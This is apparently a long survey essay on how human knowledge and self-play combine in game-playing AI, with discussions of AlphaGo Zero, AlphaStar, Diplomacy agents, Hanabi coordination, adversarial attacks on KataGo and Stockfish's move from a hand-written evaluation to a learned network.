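A neural network rarely gives a move a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that a program that considers only moves proposed by its own network may never sample a good move if its probability is too low, and so may never learn that it is good. In one of their examples, exactly two of Austria's possible turns would dislodge a crucial French unit, and the chance of picking one of them at random is about one in a million. A program that learns from scratch can have this problem too. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the root of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that it could try any legal move.

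The penalty can also protect good human knowledge. If a learner gets each move of the five-move line right 80% of the time, the line wins about 46.6% of games, less than the simple alternative, and an unrestricted learner would give it up. If people choose the line nine times in ten and β = 0.05, the penalized learner still chooses it about 82% of the time. This gives the learner practice, and once its per-move accuracy passes 87%, it no longer needs the penalty to keep the line.

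### What AlphaGo Zero's matches compare

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known evidence that a learner should avoid human data. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting the winners of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training.

This comparison shows that self-play beat imitation, but it does not show that self-play from a random start beats self-play from a human start, because the imitating network never went on to play against itself. The conclusion that reinforcement learning achieved "much better asymptotic performance" than training on human expert data is likewise limited to a comparison with imitation alone.

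After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned from both human games and self-play, so this match comes closer to testing the effect of starting from human games. But AlphaGo Lee's network also had an older design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of self-play games, changing the type of layers added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point advantage should win almost every game, so the new design could account for much of the result.

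AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's architecture, learning algorithm and search. After 40 days of training with a larger network than in its first run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Master started from human games, received hand-designed features and used rollouts, and any of these could have weakened it. The rollouts, for example, could have made its evaluations of positions worse during every search, regardless of what it had learned from people.

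The match shows that a program does not need human games to play Go at the highest level. It leaves open whether AlphaGo Master would have caught up without the features and rollouts, or with longer training.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over the production of training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. This rule prevented AlphaGo Zero from playing worse for a while in order to reach a better strategy later. Its random initial parameters therefore gave it a different starting point but no general way to escape local optima.

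### Games that are hard to explore

In Go, even random play ends in a win for one side, and a learner can build on that. In StarCraft II, where a player commands many units in real time, there are far more possible actions, and a useful strategy may require a long sequence of them. StarCraft II is closer to the five-move line, and DeepMind used human games to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program.

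According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. Its policy also received a summary of a strategy taken from human data, such as a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units). AlphaStar also used a penalty for straying from human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues note that researchers have typically used such penalties to help programs learn from less data and explore.

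Imitating human games was enough to rank a version of AlphaStar above 84% of human players. Agents that started from imitation then trained in a league by playing one another. DeepMind (2019) reports that after this training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, so starting from human play did not confine it to average human ability. The improvement shows what reinforcement learning added to imitation, but not how AlphaStar would have performed without human games.

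OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, learned by self-play without human games, but people still helped it explore. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* attributes OpenAI Five's success with a huge set of possible actions to careful reward shaping by experts. Reward shaping means rewarding the learner for progress as well as for winning. In the five-move example, a bonus of 0.04 for each right move would raise the line's value for a beginner who is right half the time from 0.41 to 0.51, just above the simple alternative, so the beginner would keep practising the line. The experts' knowledge of what counts as progress guided OpenAI Five's exploration as recorded games guided AlphaStar's, which the relocation view would predict.

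Two-player Diplomacy shows how far a program can get without either. A player's units all move at once, and a single turn often offers more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA from random parameters, with no human games and no reward shaping, on a popular version that pits France against Austria. To find moves that its network did not propose, DORA:

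1. took a good combination of orders from its current strategy;
2. picked a random location on the map and gave new orders to the units around it;
3. repeated this to build a pool of variations;
4. added the variation that did best against the opponent's current strategy.

Because DORA changed the orders of several neighbouring units together, it could cross small valleys like the one between the old and new strategies. In a comparison of training methods, this search raised the program's rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo, while trying completely random orders raised it only to 956. The search relied on the designers' assumptions that a variation on a good move is more likely to be good and that nearby units most need to coordinate. They call locality "a powerful inductive bias and heuristic". Part of the strength of a system trained "completely from scratch" therefore came from a human rule about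 where to search.

DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top players of this version, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still well short of the global optimum, since a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit it beat it in 90.5% of games.

### When the best strategy depends on a partner

In the two-part example, one learner controlled both the opening and the plan. The parts could instead be split between two partners who win or lose together. If one partner is a person who always plays the old version and the other is a learner, the pair wins 55% of games when the learner plays the old version and 50% when it plays the new one. The new strategy is still the global optimum for a pair that can change together, but a learner that adopts it alone lowers the pair's win rate.

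Strictly competitive games between two players avoid this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in a balanced game of this kind, self-play can in principle find an equilibrium strategy, which does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. Cooperation has no such guarantee, since partners may have many equally good conventions to choose from. Language is the clearest case. Agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, and they would cooperate badly with an English speaker even if their language were excellent.

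*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Two agents that trained separately can't know which of the nine the other chose, so they score about 0.11 on average. Only the 0.9 lever stands out, and two strangers who both choose it for that reason will score 0.9.

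For a pair that trains together, the 0.9 lever is a local optimum and each of the nine others is a global optimum. But the 0.9 lever is the best choice with a stranger. A learner that switched from it to another lever would score higher in training but almost nothing with a new partner.

Other-play is a method for finding choices of this kind. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest value J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

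J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agreement to pull the third lever no longer works, because the partner's third lever may be a different one, while an agreement to pull the 0.9 lever survives.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to build one stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a given colour or rank. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good partners give them extra meaning, such as using a hint about a card to signal that it is safe to play. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them independently for each player during training.

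| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, the program predicts whether its own cards are playable, which encourages it to rely on what the hints literally reveal. All four methods do almost equally well on the usual measure, the score a program gets when playing with itself, and differ clearly only when it plays with unfamiliar partners. For example, one self-play agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another training run understood the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

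The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club. The players scored 15.75 on average with the agent trained by other-play and the extra task, and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first agent and 85% with the second. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

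Other-play used no human games, but people had to specify that colours are interchangeable, just as AlphaGo Zero's designers had specified the symmetries of the board. Hu and colleagues write that experienced players would not typically use the conventions other-play found but can easily understand them.

The method narrows the choice of conventions but does not always lead to the human one. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to signal a playable card by its rank. To get an agent that signalled by colour, the researchers had to add a reward of 0.25 for every colour hint. A small change in the rewards can also create or remove the problem of choosing between conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a miniature version of Hanabi whose original payoffs have only one best policy. The researchers made the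 payoffs symmetrical, which created two equally good conventions and a safe option for players who cannot tell which one their partner follows.

Human-designed features worked well with human partners in the card game Hanabi. In Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, an agent scored each possible move as a weighted sum of twelve factors that intermediate players suggested, such as the chance of playing a playable card. It did not look beyond the current move. The researchers fitted one set of weights to 376 decisions by a team member, then tuned another set to work well with that imitation of a person. In an internal contest with 21 human partners, the resulting agent outscored other agents that often achieve perfect scores with copies of themselves.

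The factors were more useful than people's account of how they weighed them. Kantack and colleagues started with weights meant to describe human decisions, but had to change them significantly before the agent predicted those decisions well. The choices came from only one person, so this is weak evidence about players in general, but it suggests that people can know what matters in a game without knowing how much it matters to them.

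### Human and machine conventions on one scale

Players' scores with a partner show that they share conventions, but not which ones. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured conventions in Hanabi more directly. They calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. If 30% of plays should fail based on literal information but only 5% do, the convention gap is 25 percentage points, and the players probably read more into the hints than their literal meaning.

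One study compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning. At level 1, an agent interprets past moves only literally. At each higher level, an agent is trained to assume that its partner played like an agent one level below, so it can find further meaning in a hint. The gap was 1.6 points at level 1 and 21.7 points at level 5, the highest level. In recorded human games, it was 26.2 points.

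The human players relied more on conventions than the level 5 agent did, but the agent scored higher, averaging 24.16 points to their 18.52. Much of the humans' greater reliance on conventions came from indirect reference, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. The human players belonged to an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the result may not hold for casual players.

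The agents had rediscovered some of what this community teaches and missed an especially effective part of it, but they had still found a high-scoring way to play. It is hard to say that either group is stuck at a worse local optimum than the other. A second collection of human games, chosen for their high scores, averaged 23.45 points and had an even larger convention gap, so players can rely heavily on human conventions and still play excellently.

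### Diplomacy from scratch and with human data

Full Diplomacy combines competition with cooperation. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres, and a unit often needs another unit's support to win a province. In the version without conversation, players have to show through their moves whom they will support and whom they will attack. When a game ends in a draw, player i receives the share

Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²

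where C is a player's number of centres. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on this version, again without human data. They then ran games with one copy of one program and six copies of another. They used SearchBot, which combined imitation with search, to represent play based on human data. Another program started from human games, continued with reinforcement learning, and kept using its original human-based network to propose moves during training.

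| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start program | 0.5% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start program | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each seem to have learned their own way of cooperating, which explains the results better than a simple difference in strength. One copy of DORA scored below an equal share among six copies of SearchBot, though it should have done well if it had simply found a better optimum than human play. Nor was DORA simply weaker, since one copy of SearchBot was almost wiped out among six copies of DORA. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points could not work together, and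 human data cannot be the reason because neither run had used any.

The human-start program improved greatly on SearchBot while remaining compatible with it. But its advantage in this table comes partly from its starting point and partly from the restriction on its proposed moves. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the starting point more directly in their 2022 paper, using retrained programs with identical network architectures. In games against a varied population of programs, a program with a human start and no later restriction scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%. Each figure has a standard error of one point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

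Both programs also moved away from human play as they trained. This contradicts the simple local-optimum argument, which predicts that a learner that starts from human play will stay close to it. The human start didn't give the learner a lasting advantage or permanently restrict it. Keeping the human-based proposals during training raised the score to 20%.

Diplodocus, which used the explicit penalty, did better still, with its two versions scoring 28% and 29% against the same population of programs. During training, it treated the other players as a mixture of types, some with a large β who played much like typical people and others with a small β who mostly pursued the best result. In games, it usually chose its own moves with β = 0.0001, so it could depart from human play when that gave a better result. On the first turn it used 0.01, which kept its openings more varied and closer to human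 ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the players did not know which opponent was the program.

| Program | Average score with six people | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 3 |
| Best reply to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
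| DORA | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per program, the standard errors are three or four points, small enough to distinguish Diplodocus clearly from DORA but not from the best human players or from the program that learned the best reply to an imitation of people. Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and all three chose a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

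Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the best-reply program's weakness to its poor model of people. Networks that only imitate players blunder more than the players they copy, so a program can learn to rely on mistakes that real people seldom make. Giving the simulated players some ability to pursue good results made them more realistic.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, reversed the usual order of training for a similar reason. They first trained a network by self-play in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and then trained it to imitate people. This required much less human data than starting from random parameters, and the resulting models of people generalised better to new kitchens. The method relies on people playing more like a competent self-taught agent than like a random one. In Overcooked, at least, self-play and human play were similar enough that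 learning either one first was useful for learning the other.

Diplodocus's penalty also left plenty of room for unfamiliar strategies, such as its German fleets. It mainly preserved accurate predictions of how the other six players would behave. DORA had no such predictions, and its superhuman skill in the two-player version was of little use in a game where nobody can take many centres without help.

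## Weaknesses of systems that learn without human knowledge

DORA, which beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, usually lost to a program trained to exploit it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a similar weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They trained programs that beat KataGo in almost every game, although amateur players can beat these programs.

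### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. Their method resembled AlphaGo Zero's, with two changes:

1. The adversary played against KataGo instead of copies of itself, and it trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
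2. The adversary's search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would.

A network with random parameters would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength. The adversary therefore trained against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search. It surrounded one corner, left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area, and won when KataGo passed too early. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. But the researchers used a form of Tromp–Taylor scoring, which leaves these stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around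 them.

Some readers disputed this result, the only one in the paper's first version, because they suspected that KataGo had passed to follow human conventions. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the optional settings for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these rules and received the rules in force as an input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that games under such rules made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training data, depending on which variants count. KataGo therefore made a mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the mistake concerned when to end a game, so it is weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge of Go strategy.

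The researchers then added a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. However, the rule created a new weakness in positions called seki, where whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones. Both players should pass in these positions, but KataGo no longer could, and another adversary learned to set them up.

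### Ring-shaped groups

Another adversary, trained against KataGo with the passing rule, won by a method unrelated to scoring. It induces KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person with that much search. More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour for each move on high-end consumer hardware.

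The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. People had more success with the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs, so the weakness is common to several self-taught programs.

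Wu proposes that a network passes information about a group from stone to stone, and on a ring it cannot detect when that information has returned to where it started. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. When Wang and colleagues changed a single stone to break a ring, the activity of a few units in the network's 26th layer changed sharply. This links those units to rings but does not show that the network counts liberties more than once.

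KataGo's hand-designed inputs include liberty counts only for stones with one, two or three liberties. For a group with more, the network has to estimate how long the group can survive, which an amateur can do by counting the liberties.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He spent hours adding pairs of similar positions whose rings had different numbers of liberties. Within months, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board.

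Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but not new ones.

| Defended version of KataGo | Type of attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
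|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, with ring positions in training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, with ring positions in training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further positions from new attacks | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

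In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo got into this situation even though human knowledge of the rule was built into its inputs, which mark the moves the rule forbids.

The attacks also took relatively little computation. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, however, and Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take an impractical amount.

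KataGo's public training run has continued, and KataGo's website announced a very strong new network in April 2026. The run rates networks by playing them against one another. Rings of stones are very uncommon in normal play, so a higher rating does not show that the newest networks can handle them.

### Whether human games would have helped

A simple calculation shows why self-play can leave such a weakness in place. Suppose that rings appear in a share ε of games, and that a program wins a fraction b of those games and a fraction a of the rest. It wins

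(1 − ε)a + εb

of its games overall. If rings appear in one game in 10,000, a program that loses all such games instead of half of them wins only 0.005 percentage points less often, which ordinary rating games could not detect. Training on those games gives the program almost no reason to improve. An adversary brings ε close to 1, and then b decides the match.

Training on human game records would probably not have solved this problem, because rings are rare in them too. Amateurs can defend against the attack by counting liberties, a procedure that works for a group of any shape. A program that imitated millions of human moves might still not learn that procedure.

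Rarity is also an incomplete explanation, because KataGo kept failing on variants that people find no harder than the original, even after adversarial training gave it many games in which rings mattered. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional network was responsible by building a Go program of professional strength around a transformer instead, but it also lost to ring attacks. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program has little need to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. The program can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in self-play but fails elsewhere.

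The transformer result rules out one type of network as the cause, but the cause could still be a problem common to neural networks in general. Image classifiers and language models learn from data that people supplied, and they also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, so human data gives no general protection. Wang and colleagues suggest training with a population of different opponents, as AlphaStar did, or using counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Libratus. Either would change the training method without adding human games. To tell whether the weakness comes from the lack of human data or from neural networks in general, researchers would have to train adversaries against two programs that differ only in whether they started with human data.

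In another position, a self-taught program fails at something simple even without a trained adversary. The researchers built a board on which Black can win by connecting several columns of stones. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise connects any other pair. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that KataGo has difficulty following the plan over many moves without a single mistake.

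### What KataGo's human knowledge contributes

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late and without a hand-written procedure for them, but Wang and colleagues report that Go programs can misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. They consider the problem solved in KataGo, which has an exact hand-written procedure for ladders. Its inputs mark the stones that a ladder would capture, both now and in the two previous positions, and the moves that would catch the opponent in one. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce another known failure, in which programs overlook the immediate capture of a very large group.

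Wu also used knowledge of how Go is scored to give the network more to predict during training. A finished game yields only one result, a win or a loss, which a network has to connect with hundreds of moves. But the result depends on the final score, and the score depends on who owns each point. KataGo therefore predicts the score and the ownership of every point as well. For ownership, training reduces the loss

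−w Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where o is 1 if player p ends up with point l, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is ô, and w sets the weight of this term. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the largest errors appear in that corner, so the network gets direct feedback on where it went wrong.

In the two-day runs that tested KataGo's Go-specific inputs, Wu also estimated how much longer training took without each of its other techniques.

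| Removed technique | Training time |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | 1.65× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts for ending games | 1.55× |
| Varying the amount of search between moves | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30× |
| Extra search of unlikely moves, with the wasted searches removed from the training data | 1.25× |

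If the factors can be multiplied together, the total speed-up is about 9.1. The two techniques that depend on knowledge of Go account for a factor of about 2.6, and the four general ones for about 3.6. Most of the improvement came from better general methods, which fits Sutton's advice, but knowledge of Go still cut the training time by more than half.

KataGo's full run used about 1.4 GPU-years of computation. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, used about 74 GPU-years and ended up slightly weaker. Wu attributes some of this roughly 50-fold difference to infrastructure and implementation, so it does not measure the value of human knowledge. The two runs show that programs starting from random play can reach similar strength with very different amounts of computation.

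The score also helps KataGo when it is far behind. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning has no basis for choosing between moves when they all seem certain to lose. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by KataGo's developer, programs in the style of AlphaZero play extremely badly in such positions. KataGo can still look for the move that gains the most points, which makes it useful in games with a large handicap.

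### The flying dagger and a problem from 1713

The flying dagger, a joseki named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, can follow the 3-3 invasion that AlphaGo Zero came to favour. Some variations require unusual moves. *Flying dagger tesujis*, a forum post by lightvector (Wu's online name), describes some of them as blind spots even for AI programs "if trained without aid".

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release note, confirms that Wu supplied such aid, using human and other outside data to set up about 5–10% of the training games. Some games began from outside positions. In others, he supplied a "hint", an unexpected move that might be good, and made the search examine it more deeply. KataGo still played every game against itself, so it did not learn to imitate anyone.

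Wang and colleagues write that this solved KataGo's problem with the sequence. According to the more cautious release note, the new networks should handle the flying dagger significantly better, but perhaps still imperfectly, and may even be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play.

The ratings fit that description. KataGo's training history covers 117 days without outside data, followed by 40 days of experiments with it. A large network was rated 1687 at the end of the first period and 1698, 1680 and 1690 at three later points. Its rating then rose to 1919, but the history attributes that gain to smaller training steps, not the outside data. According to KataGo's later documentation, outside data is not necessary for top-level play, though it seems to help slightly against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program for analysis.

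Wu had already tried something similar with the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The problem contains huge fights in which a choice can affect the result 100 moves later. People had studied it for years and written books about it, but Go programs missed many of the key moves. Wu trained KataGo for a further week, with about 70% of its games starting from the problem, mostly partway through human solutions or lines that KataGo itself rated highly. He did not tell KataGo which moves people thought best.

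KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising human tactics, including one very strange move found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. In the best-known human solution, Black wins by 3 points, but KataGo predicted that White would win by 1 or 2 with the new moves. Human study seemed to support the moves, although Jane Street reports no proof. The post also leaves open whether KataGo would have learned as much from the starting position alone.

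The human analysts later found errors in KataGo's play. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), a website about the problem, reports that about half the games in one series of KataGo's self-play contained mistakes, and that more search did not reliably prevent them. After further training that included these games, KataGo played far better but still not perfectly. People had to supply positions twice, first to start the learning and later to correct it.

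### NetHack and games with hidden rules

Hand-written bots, which encode human knowledge explicitly, beat learned agents in a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game with a huge variety of monsters and objects. One plausible reason is that a character's death ends the game, so an agent that learns by trial and error may rarely survive long enough to practise the later stages. A programmer who knows the game can write rules for dangers the agent has never met.

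The competition took place five years ago, and it provides little evidence about current language-model agents, whose training text may well include advice on playing NetHack. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. The agents could use experience from earlier attempts, but their networks did not change.

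Counting only the highest score in each set of attempts, the best human results averaged 84.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, averaged 80.1. But the researchers selected the human results by that same measure, and this selection favours people. Over all attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the selected human results averaged 53.5. An agent that starts with much human knowledge can therefore do well even where some of that knowledge is misleading.

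The agents' own rules of thumb could also hold them back. In a game about combining ingredients, after a single failure, one agent recorded a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, complete records of past attempts gave better results than the methods that condensed them into lessons or procedures, but with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods had higher average scores.

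### Speed, rare cases and knowledge that becomes unnecessary

KataGo's ownership predictions mainly speed up learning by helping the network find its mistakes sooner. AlphaZero reached a very high level without them by using far more computation. The predictions were still helping at the end of KataGo's two-day training runs.

The flying dagger positions cover lines that KataGo seldom reached by itself, so their value hardly shows in a rating. More of the same self-play may not replace them, because a program that avoids a line gets no practice at it, as in the five-move example. A human opponent can still play that line, and someone using KataGo for analysis may ask about it.

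Further training makes other knowledge unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero discovered common joseki without human games, and AlphaZero learned without using the board's symmetries. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, cites a study that compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program derived from AlphaZero, with perfect play in chess endgames. More training and deeper search both made the program choose perfect moves more often.

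The knowledge of ladders built into KataGo's inputs helps it learn faster and also prevents mistakes that more search may not prevent.

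## Hand-written code, heuristics and algorithms

KataGo's ladder procedure is ordinary hand-written code. In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, predicted that neural networks would replace much of this kind of code, which he called Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, people state an objective and supply data, and an optimisation procedure searches for network weights that meet the objective. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quotes his forecast that many future programmers would collect, clean and label data for networks instead of writing intricate programs.

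In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy later named verifiability as the best predictor of where this will happen first. A network can learn a task well if it can practise: it can start each attempt afresh, it can make many attempts, and something can reward the result. Chess meets all three conditions, but much other software does not. Trencseni (2025) observes in the blog post *Karpathy* that operating-system kernels, browsers and most business logic still run on conventional code.

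### Stockfish's evaluation

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions only with a weighted sum of hand-designed features. On 6 August that year, its developers added a small neural network as an alternative. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 Elo in two tests totaling 100,000 games, so the new version scored about 63% against the old one.

The network, called NNUE, came from computer shogi. Its speed depends on a trick that people designed. Each input is 1 or 0 and represents a fact such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on e5". If S is the set of inputs that equal 1, the first layer computes

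a = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over i in S

where b and the w's are learned. When the knight moves to f3, the program subtracts one w and adds another instead of computing the whole sum again. Even so, Stockfish examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as with the old formula, so the network's judgements have to be good enough to make up for a smaller search.

The first networks learned those judgements from the formula they replaced. According to *Chess AI* (2021), developers trained them to predict the classical evaluation's score after a moderate-depth search. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from the results of search, but its search began with a random network, while Stockfish's began with decades of human chess knowledge. The relocation view describes Stockfish well at this stage, because the human formula had moved from the program into its training data.

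The developers then changed the source of the training data. For version 14, they combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish's own engine with billions scored by the self-taught Leela Chess Zero. By version 19, the latest release, a Leela network had rescored all of the hundreds of billions of training positions, according to Stockfish's release notes. The old formula probably now has little influence on the network's training.

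| Stockfish version | Main change to the evaluation | Gain over the previous major version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Learned network added, hand-written formula kept | About 130 Elo |
| 13 | Network retrained on billions of positions | At least 35 Elo |
| 14 | Leela's scores added to the training data, larger network | Four times as many game pairs won as lost |
| 16.1 | Hand-written formula removed | Up to 27 Elo |
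| 18 | Inputs for threats added | Up to 46 Elo |
| 19 | Inputs for pairs of pawns added | Up to 44 Elo |

Doggers reports the estimate for version 12 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, and the other figures come from the developers. Each figure covers a whole release, including changes to the search, so the table does not isolate the effect of the evaluation. The gain for version 16.1 is relative to version 16.

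Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation in July 2023. The notes to the build *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) describe the evaluation as probably the best of its kind but unimportant for the engine's strength. It made up roughly a quarter of the code. By then, Stockfish used it only for positions nearly decided by a large material advantage, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the deletion weakened the engine by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo. The developers accepted this small loss to avoid maintaining the code. They gave the nearly decided positions to a second, smaller network in version 16.1 and removed that network in version 19.

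By this stage the formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. This fits the displacement view, since human knowledge helped train its successor and then became a burden once the successor improved.

### Human features return to Stockfish

According to the 2023 notes, the developers had kept the classical code partly because they hoped it would suggest further inputs for the network, but it had not. Two years later, however, they added inputs for threats, which the old formula had also covered. Each new input represents a pair of pieces on particular squares and is switched on when the first piece attacks the second piece's square (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). The work took over half a year, and the change gained about 14 Elo in one test.

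The network could in principle work out attacks from the positions of the pieces. But it is shallow, and it has very little time for each position, because Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. The new inputs presumably save the network that work. In April 2026, anematode added inputs for pawns that can push against other pawns (*Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). Version 19 introduced pawn-pair features and removed threat features that had become redundant.

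In the old formula, programmers decided both that threats mattered and how many points each kind was worth. With these inputs, they decide only which facts the network receives, and training determines what those facts are worth. KataGo's liberty inputs work the same way.

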